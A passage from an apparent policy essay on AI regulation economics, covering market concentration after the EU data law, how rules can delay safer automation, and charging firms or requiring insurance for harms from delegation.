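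Some evidence of this effect comes from another industry. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites after the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018. The sites used about 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers at first and were more likely to keep the largest ones, so the market became more concentrated. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted longer in advertising. If AI rules had the same effect, the remaining companies would each bear more of any common loss and so have more reason to be careful, but each one's mistakes would also do more damage.

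Rules can also delay automation that would make people safer. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year in a city and driverless cars would cause 60. A rule that required human drivers for two extra years would lead to 80 more deaths. Regulators who don't know which kinds of delegation are dangerous will sometimes block the safe ones, and they may also misjudge the dangerous ones, as Canada's government misjudged the cod.

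Charging firms for the harm they do to others would target dangerous delegation more precisely. In the example of the 100 firms, a firm that dropped review would pay for the $99 million of losses that fell on the rest, so it would keep the review layer. A firm whose delegation harmed nobody would pay nothing. But a company worth $1 billion can't pay for a disaster that costs $100 billion, so liability afterwards deters it too little. It would have to pay in advance, for instance by buying insurance, and someone would first have to estimate the risk.
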